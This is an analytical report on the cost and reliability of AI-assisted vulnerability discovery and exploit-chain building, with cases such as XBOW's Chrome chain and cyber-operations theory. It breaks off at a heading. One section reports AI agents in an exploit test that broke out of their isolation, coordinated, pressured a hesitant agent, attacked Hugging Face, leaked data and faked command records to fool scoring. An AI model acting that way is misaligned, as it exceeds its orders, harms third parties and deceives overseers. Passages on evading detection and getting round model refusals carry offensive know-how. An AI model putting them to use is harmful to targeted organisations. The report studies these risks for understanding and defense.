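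Failures can cost more than that. SEC-bench's *Claude Code (v2.1.81) + Opus 4.6 (high)* covers the same kind of test with a different model, and many of the failed attempts there cost between $10 and $32 each. The cost of a single successful attempt therefore leaves out the money spent on failures. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed includes it. If every attempt cost $10 and 39 out of 103 succeeded, each success would cost about $26. If only one in a thousand succeeded, each success would cost $10,000.

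When a claim needs human judgement, people cost more than computing. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program that runs in practically every phone, car and server. In May 2026 he received a report on a Mythos Preview scan of curl's code, which listed five vulnerabilities that the model had labelled confirmed. His security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug, as Stenberg explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

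Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better. The comparison is slightly biased against Mythos, as Stenberg partly acknowledges, because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. Curl is also among the most heavily tested C programs, so finding few bugs there does not mean Mythos would find few in a browser or a print server.

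Anthropic's own check gave a much more favourable result. The company hired security contractors to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and they chose exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Both results can be right, because Anthropic ranks its findings and sends the most severe ones to the contractors, while Stenberg's team judged whatever the model found in one unusually clean program. The curl developers also know which odd behaviours are deliberate, and an outside contractor may not.

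By November the errors were of a different kind. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdict:

| Verdict by the curl team | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
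| Wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Stenberg writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the agents were now finding real mistakes but overrating them. The same scanner also led to the discovery of one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg thinks an attempt to exploit it would most likely just cause a crash.

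In the November batch, the curl team judged nine reports for every vulnerability it confirmed. Suppose an expert costs $25,000 a month to employ, or about $156 an hour, and needs an hour for each report. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs about $1,400 in labour, even if the AI scan is free.

An attacker can avoid much of that work. Stenberg's team can't ignore reports, because some describe real flaws that would leave users exposed, but an attacker can have an agent try to exploit every candidate and discard those that fail. False reports then use up computing time instead of expert hours. The attacker will still find few useful flaws if the software contains few. Of the fifty vulnerabilities claimed in the May scan and the November email, six were confirmed, all of low severity.

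### Building an exploit

AI models could find flaws well before they could do much to exploit them. In early 2026, Claude wrote an exploit for a Firefox flaw, but it worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. Anthropic noted that the model was not yet writing full exploit chains.

A few weeks later, Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on every test Anthropic reported. The table lists its results alongside those from the two academic benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

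| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Full control of a program, one run at each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks, using the intended flaw | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, using any flaw | 36 | 226 | Cheng and colleagues |
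| ExploitBench, running code in V8, 41 flaws | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |

In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview later succeeded 181 times. Those 181 successes all relied on one set of flaws, so they are not 181 different ways into Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed those flaws in the next version. The test program also left out the sandbox that surrounds web pages in the real browser, so even a perfect exploit would have been only the first step in an attack.

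The test with 7,000 entry points is closer to what an attacker does, because the agents had to find a flaw as well as exploit it. The entry points, which are places where a program accepts data from outside, came from about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded each run's worst crash on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 got past the second level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

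A success rate of one in 700 runs is useful to an attacker who is willing to break into any of a thousand projects. Someone targeting one particular program can't expect much from a single run and would have to pay for a deeper search, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD.

The ExploitGym results also show that capable agents sometimes break in without using the flaw that the researchers meant them to exploit. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of its 226 successes, where success meant obtaining a secret value that proved the break-in. The benchmark's designers have good reason to leave these cases out of the main score, but they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

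Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview took less than a day and less than $2,000 to build one of the more difficult exploits in their report. The model started from known, patched flaws in the Linux kernel and produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. They also say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote system, went home, and had a working exploit the next morning. If that is typical, AI reduces both the time needed to build an exploit and the dependence on the few people who know how.

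Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs was unconvinced by Anthropic's report. In SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), he objects that some of the tests gave the model detailed descriptions of known flaws, that the model failed to exploit the Linux flaws it had found by itself, and that outsiders could not check the claims because Anthropic had not released the model.

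Swift's point about the descriptions is fair, so the tests that started from nothing matter more. He is partly right about Linux. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the flaws that an attacker might reach over a network, because Linux has several layers of protection. But in nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control. The objection about access matters much less now than it did in April, because outsiders have done comparable work with models that anyone can use.

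In April, a researcher at the security company Hacktron had Claude Opus build an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome from flaws that were already public. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of human help. At an assumed $156 an hour, that help cost about $3,100, more than the AI. Three months later, the same researcher tried newer models on a similar task. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built an exploit for a recent version of Chrome and needed only limited nudges, according to Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. OpenAI has also trained a model for exploit development, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

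None of these exploits alone would get an attacker from a web page to the rest of an up-to-date computer, so they earn smaller rewards than a full chain of Chrome exploits, for which Google pays up to $250,000. David Brumley, one of ExploitBench's two creators, estimated in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* that Google might pay up to $10,000 for the kind of V8 exploit that Mythos Preview could build about half the time.

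### A Chrome chain in six days

XBOW collected that $250,000 for a three-flaw chain that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the company, built from 2 to 7 August 2026. He used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. XBOW calculated from its own usage logs that the AI charges came to about $40,000.

The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, built demonstrations of the flaws and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. The Hacker News reports that XBOW's people chose which parts of Chrome to attack, gave the agents background, challenged their results and decided which pieces to join. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) adds in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that he and his colleagues split the work into several narrower searches that ran in parallel, rather than asking one agent to produce the whole exploit.

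That division of labour suggests that joining exploits still depended on expert judgement. A flaw that is useless by itself can be valuable as the middle link of a chain, and somebody has to see what it could connect to. The agents did most of the work, but a person with no experience of browsers might have spent the same $40,000 and ended up with unrelated bugs.

Google's involvement makes this better evidence than most company announcements. According to 蕃新聞's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), which carries XBOW's press release, Google's engineers reproduced and confirmed the exploits before fixing the flaws, and the award was the first for a full chain under the 2026 rules. But Google's engineers could not check the AI bill or the number of hours, so those figures come only from XBOW.

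Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a chain like this used to take a team of four between six and nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months of work. With the same assumed cost of $25,000 a month for each expert, the comparison looks like this:

| | Before AI | XBOW, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 1 |
| Time | 6–9 months | 6 days |
| Labour | $600,000–900,000 | about $6,000 |
| AI charges | none | about $40,000 |
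| Total | $600,000–900,000 | about $46,000 |

By this estimate, the chain cost between a twentieth and a thirteenth of what it would have cost before. Assuming a different salary would change the ratio but would not eliminate the saving.

The older figure of 24 to 36 person-months for three exploits is an estimate by Dolan-Gavitt, whose employer benefits if it is high. But it fits what others in the trade have said. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated six to eighteen months per exploit, which would be 18 to 54 person-months for three.

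Labour has also fallen from the entire cost to about an eighth of it. This may matter more than the total cost to a government or company with money but few specialists. Good exploit developers are scarce, but anyone with an account can buy computing power, at least until the provider detects the misuse and cuts off access.

### The months before the six days

The $46,000 covers one week in August, but XBOW had been working towards this kind of exploit since January. Its first full Chrome chain took two months. By August, the company had agents it knew how to direct, staff who had recently done the same work, and spare components for the exploit. It needed one of these because Google already knew about one of the flaws.

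The cost of the first chain depends on how many people worked on it and how intensively they ran the agents. If one person built it with a total AI bill like the one in August, the labour would have cost $50,000 and the whole chain about $90,000. If four people worked on it for the full two months and ran the agents as intensively as XBOW did in August, the labour would have cost $200,000 and the AI about $400,000. The total would then be about $600,000, as much as the cheapest chain built without AI.

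The second scenario is probably too pessimistic, since few teams run agents at full capacity for two months. But it shows that an organisation that needs only one chain may save much less than the headline figure, while one that keeps building them can spread the initial expense. If the first chain costs $600,000 and each later one costs $46,000, the average is $323,000 for two chains and about $101,000 for ten. This assumes that later sets of flaws are as easy to find as the second, which may well be wrong.

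It is also unclear how much of the improvement from two months to six days came from practice and how much from better models. If it came mostly from practice, a newcomer would still face a long and expensive first attempt, whereas if it came mostly from better models, the next newcomer would start roughly where XBOW was in August.

Calif's own Chrome chain, a less spectacular case, used five flaws to get from V8 into the separate part of Chrome that handles graphics. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes three months of part-time work, from the discovery of the first flaw in March 2026 to a reliable exploit in early June. Three people used a mixture of Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work, and they earned $117,000 in rewards from Google. Calif estimates that the job would have taken six months to a year without AI.

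AI therefore made Calif's work two to four times faster. If part-time means half-time, the three people worked 4.5 person-months, which would cost about $112,000 in wages at the assumed rate, excluding AI charges. The rewards would barely have covered those wages. XBOW had a newer model, fewer flaws to chain together and months of practice on the same target, and any of these could explain part of the gap. Calif's experience is probably the better guide for a competent team building its first exploit chain in 2026.

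Companies also choose what to announce. XBOW and its competitors would have little reason to publicise a sprint that used up $40,000 and produced nothing. Some failures become public, such as Mythos Preview's failures with remote Linux exploits and the Kimi K3 agent's with Calif's Mac flaws, but readers mostly see the attempts that worked. To calculate a fair average cost, readers would need a company to publish its total spending for a year and every target it tried. The benchmarks help because their designers fix the list of tasks in advance and count the failures.

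### Testing

XBOW demonstrated its chain by having a web page open the Windows calculator from a test version of Chrome. That proves the exploit works, and a researcher reporting it to Google would have little left to do. An attacker still has to make it work reliably on the versions that the targets run.

Attackers need to do more testing when their targets are more varied. Carlini and colleagues point out that exploits often depend on the exact build of a program, so compiling the same kernel with different settings can break one. An attacker interested in twenty versions of a phone's software may need twenty rounds of testing and adjustment. Agents can do much of this themselves when the target is a program they can copy and restart, but somebody has to buy and set up physical devices. Calif's team already had a working Chrome exploit but needed extra weeks to make it reliable.

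There is less public evidence on the cost of testing than on the cost of any of the other four jobs, because the people who take testing most seriously sell to governments and don't publish. AI probably saves less on testing than on finding flaws, where an agent can try thousands of ideas on a single copy of the code.

### Easier and harder targets

The choice of target can affect the cost more than the choice of model. The security company Searchlight Cyber gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the source code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. In just over ten hours, for about $25, the model found a flaw and worked out how to use it to run code on the server without logging in, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. XBOW's Chrome chain, developed with a model from the same family, cost about 1,600 times as much.

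Even if Searchlight had several failed runs before the successful one, the difference would still be very large, and hardening explains much of it. A website's server software often has no inner and outer sandbox to get through, so one good flaw may be enough. Mythos Preview's results with operating systems follow the same pattern. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and built a remote exploit for it within hours, with no human help, because the usual protections didn't cover that part of the code. Thousands of scans of the Linux kernel, where those protections did apply, produced no remote exploit.

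AI has made both poorly protected software and hardened browsers much cheaper to break, but the difference in price still affects which targets are worth attacking. At $25, an attacker can try almost any poorly protected website. An exploit chain for a hardened browser has fallen from $600,000 to $46,000, but it still takes months of preparation, and the attacker needs a target worth at least that much.

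Some attackers also have trouble getting a model to help them. Techzine notes that GPT-5.6 Sol allows a fairly broad range of security work and that Anthropic's Fable 5 does not. Even GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some requests that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber will carry out. A criminal may have to disguise the task, split it up or use a weaker model without these restrictions. These workarounds add costs that security companies' figures leave out.

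Nearly all the prices above are for software whose source code is public, including Chrome, Linux and WordPress. Much of the software attackers care about is closed-source, including Windows, large parts of iOS, and the software on network devices that offices use as gateways. For these products, an attacker usually has only the compiled program, which is much harder to understand than source code.

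Models can partly make up for missing source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct a plausible version of the code from the compiled program, search it, and check each suspected flaw against the original. They report finding flaws and exploits this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including ways to take full control of a smartphone and to raise an ordinary user's permissions on desktop computers. The unreleased Anthropic model later built complete attacks on Safari and Windows in the laboratory, which is further evidence that withholding source code does not make software safe.

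These examples prove that the work is possible, but they don't establish how often it succeeds or what it costs. The reconstruction is an extra step, and mistakes in it can lead an agent to pursue flaws that the real program doesn't have. XBOW spent $46,000 on Chrome, but an attacker can't assume that an iPhone exploit chain would cost the same, because the target is a different product.

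## What makes an exploit and an operation reliable

A cheap exploit chain is little use to an attacker if it fails on the computer they built it for. How often it works depends partly on where they try it, so it helps to separate three measures:

- Lab reliability is how often the exploit works when its developer runs it on a copy of the program.
- Field reliability is how often it works on the versions, settings and hardware that the targets actually have.
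- Operational reliability is how often the whole operation gets the attacker what they want before anyone discovers it.

An exploit can do well on one measure of reliability and badly on another. In late August 2026, espionage groups began using a kit that the security company Proofpoint calls BlueMoon, which attacks Chrome and then Windows. *4 Spy Groups Used BlueMoon on Chrome, Windows in One Week* (Jungco, 2026) reports that four groups used it in the same week against targets in the United States and Southeast Asia. But the Windows part works only on older builds, according to Codekeeper's *Chrome Zero-Day Exploit Spread to Four Spy Groups Within Days*. A group could see the kit succeed in a hundred out of a hundred tests on an old copy of Windows and still fail against an office that keeps Windows up to date. The browser exploits might still work there, but the attacker would probably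 be stuck inside Chrome's sandbox.

An operation can also fail after every exploit has worked, for example because the stolen account has no access to the files the attacker wants.

### What a failed attempt costs

A chain of exploits is less reliable than its parts. If three exploits each work 90% of the time, the chain works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The other 27% of attempts fail. Often the browser tab closes and the victim reloads the page, but sometimes a crash report reaches an analyst who works out what caused it. If a third of failures expose a flaw this way, each use carries a 9% risk of losing the chain. On average, the chain would then last about eleven uses, of which about eight would get the attacker in.

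The table shows how the result changes with the number of exploits and the reliability of each, still assuming that a third of failures expose a flaw.

| Exploits in the chain | Each one works | Whole chain works | Risk of loss per use | Average uses per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 9% | 11 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 14% | 7 |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 2% | 51 |
| 5 | 98% | 90% | 3% | 31 |

Raising the reliability of each exploit in a three-part chain from 90% to 98% increases the chain's success rate by less than a third, but the chain lasts almost five times as many uses, on average, before it first fails. This is a modest gain for a criminal who plans to use the chain against everyone at once, but a much larger one for an agency that wants to use it for years. The difference helps explain why some government buyers insist on separate tests.

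The one-third figure is only an illustration, and attackers keep the real figures secret. The calculation also assumes that the exploits fail independently. If one unusual setting on the victim's computer causes all three to fail, the failures overlap and the chain works more than 73% of the time. A successful attack can also expose a flaw if someone later finds the intruder and traces the intrusion back to it, so the real risk of loss may be higher than 9%.

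Attackers can sometimes try again after a failure that nobody noticed. If they keep trying until the chain either works or is detected, they get in 89% of the time and lose the chain the other 11%. They can retry against someone who visits a booby-trapped news site every morning, but not against someone who opens a single link and then becomes suspicious.

### What AI can test and what it can't

AI should help most with lab reliability. An agent can run an exploit, look at why it failed, change it and run it again all night. To show with 95% confidence that an exploit fails less than 2% of the time, a developer needs about 150 runs in a row without a failure. Testing 20 versions of the target this way would take about 3,000 runs, which is tedious work that an agent could take over from a person.

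Agents can improve field reliability in the same way if the attacker knows which versions the targets use and can get copies of them. That is easy for a browser and harder for phones and network devices.

The attacker usually can't get a copy of the target's whole network. The network may include software written by the target's staff, monitoring rules no outsider has seen, and people who react differently to a strange message. A few thousand successful lab runs are no evidence of how an attack will fare against a monitoring program the lab doesn't have. Even a close copy can mislead. The simulated Mac that Suiche's agent used was quieter than a real one, which made the agent's job harder.

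An attacker can learn more about the target by breaking in and looking around, but that carries the risk of discovery that the testing was meant to reduce.

The models also do better at separate tasks than at whole attacks. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a working full chain on its own. XBOW's experts got a working full chain from the same model by directing it, and Anthropic's unreleased model has built several in the laboratory, so OpenAI's result reflects one model and its test conditions rather than a lasting limit on AI.

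### Spare parts

An attacker cannot learn from testing whether someone else already knows about a flaw. During XBOW's six-day sprint, one version of its exploit chain used a flaw that Google turned out to know about already. According to The Hacker News, XBOW had built the exploit from interchangeable parts and had backups ready, so it replaced that part and the chain still worked.

Without the backup, XBOW might have lost a $250,000 reward. For a spy agency in the same position, the exploit chain could have stopped working as soon as Google released its fix.

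Suppose each flaw in a three-part chain has a one in five chance of already being known to the software's maker. The chance that all three are still secret is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the attacker has one spare flaw for each part, with the same odds, a part is lost only when the maker knows about both flaws, which happens 4% of the time. The attacker can then assemble a secret chain 88% of the time.

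Keeping a spare version of each part doubles the number of flaws an attacker has to find, which few teams could afford before AI. At XBOW's costs, any group that can afford the first version can realistically afford a spare.

But 88% is probably too optimistic, because it only holds if the flaws are unrelated. If a model finds two similar flaws in the same part of Chrome, Google's own AI search may well find both in the same week. A spare gives better protection if it uses a different type of flaw, or one in a different part of the program. It also has to give the next exploit in the chain the same starting point as the original did, or the attacker has to rebuild the rest of the chain.

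Backup parts are more useful between operations than during one. XBOW learned about the problem in time to switch. But an attacker who doesn't find out that a part has stopped working until it fails on the victim's phone may never get to use the backup.

### Why cyber operations often disappoint

Better exploits may not help much when operations fail for other reasons. *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article by Maschmeyer, offers a general theory of why cyber operations achieve less than many strategists expect. Maschmeyer compares hacking with older forms of subversion, such as placing spies inside an enemy's institutions. In both cases, the attacker secretly uses weaknesses in someone else's system to turn it against its owner.

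This approach is cheaper than war and less risky, but it takes a lot of work to get in and stay hidden. Maschmeyer argues that this work limits three things:

- speed, the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect
- intensity, which combines how badly the operation harms each target with how many targets it harms
- control over the system and over the effects the attacker produces through it

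He expects an attacker who gains in any one of these to lose something in the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the system, so they can do less with it and are less able to predict what will happen. An attacker who hits thousands of machines can't study each of them. NotPetya, the destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, did enormous damage but also spread to companies around the world.

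Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports. He studied five major operations that aimed to interfere with an election, sabotage infrastructure or disrupt the economy. He chose this conflict because Russia, one of the world's leading cyber powers, had years to attack a much weaker country and should have found it easy to succeed. He found that the trade-off still limited what Russia achieved.

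That choice makes the result more convincing than five operations picked at random would, but it still rests on five operations by one country against another, all from before AI could do this work. The study also covers only operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something, not those that just collect information. Espionage may suffer less from the trade-off, because a spy can work slowly on a few targets and doesn't want to break anything.

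Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the theory's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use doesn't account for several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that attackers can use cyber operations in many settings, but that every operation faces the trade-off because it depends on secret exploitation. He added that operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent.

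Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits that prediction fairly well. CNAS judges that cyberattacks played a relatively modest part, though many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive. CNAS's explanation is that sophisticated attacks take a long time to prepare, so it is hard to have one ready when an army needs it.

Russia also struggled to sustain its cyber operations once the war had started. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian operations became much cruder within weeks. The attackers had used up their initial technical resources and fell back on simpler, more opportunistic methods.

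### Which of these limits AI relaxes

The Just Security article summarises a 2026 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on future AI systems that could run a whole campaign without human help. The study calls these highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. To qualify, a system would have to manage operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The article suggests they could be feasible before the end of the decade. Maschmeyer's theory depends on several separate limits, and the case for AI relaxing them is stronger for some than others.

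The shortage of skilled people is the clearest case. According to the study, one deployment of agents will do the work of an entire organisation, with many copies working at the same time. The lone operator behind the print-server attack has already shown this on a small scale. With such agents in 2022, Russia might have been able to replace its tools as fast as it used them up.

AI also shortens preparation, but less than it shortens exploit development. An attacker still has to learn how the target's network works, find out who has access to what, and sometimes wait for a particular person to log in. AI agents can read documents and map a network much faster than people. But an intruder that opens ten thousand files in an hour is easier to notice than one that opens fifty a day, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to slow the agents down.

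AI removes most of the extra labour of attacking more targets, but not the extra risk of discovery. Suppose each target has an independent 2% chance of noticing the intrusion and reporting it. An operation against ten targets then has an 82% chance of staying secret. Against 395, the number of organisations GreyNoise counted in the print-server case, the chance is about one in three thousand. The operator in that case probably didn't care about being discovered, but a spy agency using a zero-day would.

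The study describes ways AI could make each intrusion harder to notice. Agents could keep changing their behaviour so that defenders can't recognise them from earlier attacks. An attacker could also leave a small AI model on the hacked computer to sort through files and send back only the most valuable ones, which would reduce suspicious traffic and require fewer instructions from outside. Just Security reports that Google has already seen early versions of malware that uses AI. Claims about how well such tools would evade good defenders, who also have AI, are still mostly forecasts.

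Using someone else's AI model also creates a new way to get caught. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding tool, Claude Code, into helping attack about thirty targets. The group automated 80–90% of the operation, but Anthropic could see what the group was doing. The attackers gained speed and scale but lost secrecy, much as Maschmeyer's theory would predict. They could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines, though it might be less capable.

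AI may help attackers least with maintaining control. A model can help an attacker understand an unfamiliar system and predict the effects of changing it. But the victim still owns the system and can disconnect a machine, reset passwords or install an update the attacker didn't expect. The attacker also has to control any AI agents used in the operation.

### Agents that leave their orders

OpenAI lost control of some of its agents in July 2026 while testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

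METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' messages and records.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not do what the test required. They began looking for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. METR concludes that they joined the attack because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help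 other agents.

Judged only on their hacking, the agents did very well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and that they had spread to several groups of servers by the next day. They did this on a real company's systems rather than a practice target.

It failed as an operation. METR notes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it rebuild the timeline and separate the real damage from decoys.

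The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They could already produce the correct answers but believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

The incident is weak evidence about how well AI agents can stay hidden, because the agents involved were working on a test and had no orders to spy on anyone. An intelligence agency would give its agents different instructions and watch them more closely. The incident is much better evidence about how hard it can be to keep a large group of agents within their orders.

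The agents influenced one another. One paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One group of agents also kept blocking another group's work and ignored its requests to stop.

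Some agents also made their own records unreliable. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found at least 96 cases in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. These were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scoring system rather than people. But an operator who relied on such records could be seriously misled about what the agents did inside a foreign ministry.

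Two other details would worry a spy agency even more. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. And OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. A government using such agents could learn from the news that it had broken into a foreign company.

These agents had unusually strong reasons to misbehave. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. It also found that the agents rarely gave up, and that those using very large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible for the misbehavior. Agents with achievable goals might have stayed within the rules. But breaking into a well-defended target is a lot like that test, because it is very hard, it may be impossible,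 and the operator wants agents that don't give up.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents besides OpenAI's, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users.

The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going outside its orders, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent in an operation of a thousand will. That calculation assumes the agents act independently, but in July agents persuaded each other, so one bad decision could spread to hundreds of them.

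CNAS argues that unreliable AI is less of a problem for attackers who don't mind collateral damage, because they lose less when something goes wrong. A criminal gang may not care if its AI agents also break into a company it wasn't targeting. But the same mistake could end the operation of an intelligence agency that is trying to read one ministry's email without starting a diplomatic crisis.

If an agency required a person to approve every risky step, and 700 agents each requested approval once an hour, someone would have to make a decision roughly every five seconds. The agency would have to employ many supervisors, run fewer agents, or let agents spend much of their time waiting.

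## How long an exploit lasts, and what it costs to replace

Even an exploit that works every time is useful only for a limited period. Many of the patches that stop exploits from working result from rediscovery, when someone else independently finds a flaw the attacker has kept secret. If the finder tells the software's maker, the attacker can use the exploit only until the patch reaches the targets. If the finder is a rival agency that also keeps the flaw secret, the exploit still works, but a mistake by either group can now expose it.

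### Two measurements from 2017

The longest record of secret flaws comes from a private research group whose work resembles that of government hackers. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, obtained the group's data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) estimates that the flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

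Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon used survival analysis, which doctors use to estimate lifespans while some patients are still alive. The 6.9-year figure is therefore partly a forecast, and it assumes that later years would resemble the ones in the data.

In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over a typical 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. At a steady loss of 5.7% a year, the flaws would last more than 17 years on average, so rediscovery probably wasn't the only thing that ended them. For example, some disappeared when developers rewrote the code. The 5.7% is also a median, so a few years with much higher losses would barely change it.

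Some people in the trade thought RAND's average of 6.9 years was far too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown of Exodus, which had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer. He put the average closer to one year, ranging from one month to three years. This is only one person's impression, but he also pointed out that patching and disclosure had increased greatly in the previous five years, and RAND's data go back to 2002.

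In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery differently, using the bug records of four open-source projects to count the serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
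| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some of that speed comes from measuring rediscovery by repeat reports, since hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is public.

### Why the two studies disagree

The flaws in the bug records were probably easier to find. Bug hunters who want the same reward tend to search the same places with the same public tools, so several of them find the same easy flaws. Herr and colleagues report that Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next tier down, which fits this explanation. RAND's research group was looking for flaws it could exploit and had no reason to report them.

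The studies also differed in whose finds they counted. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if any second person reported it. RAND counted it only if the finder made it public, so its data would miss a foreign agency that found the flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry most about such secret finds.

The true rate could be higher than either number. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one team. Herr and colleagues also looked at a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in it, or 20%, but five flaws are far too few to establish the true rate.

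In 2017, an agency with unusual skills and targets could reasonably have relied on RAND's figure in its planning. Herr and colleagues' figure is a better guide when many people search the same software with the same tools, which AI has made much more common.

### Shorter lives in current software

A later RAND study for the US Marine Corps, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found much shorter lives. It covered 233 flaws patched between 2014 and 2022, most of them zero-days that attackers had used. For each flaw, it counted the days from the last major software release before the flaw was discovered until the patch.

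| Type of product | Flaws | Median life | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software, including browsers | 98 | 63 days | 126 days |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 days | 165 days |
| Phones | 20 | 91 days | 132 days |
| Office networks and mail servers | 10 | 510 days | 1,115 days |
| Home network equipment | 8 | 1,169 days | 1,078 days |

These figures underestimate how long a secret flaw lasts. A flaw could enter the data only after someone had discovered it, so the best-kept secrets are missing. Many of the flaws were also older than the release from which their lifetimes were measured. The differences between products are more useful. Flaws in network equipment lasted several times as long as flaws in browsers and phones, although the network figures are based on only 18 cases.

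### The half-day

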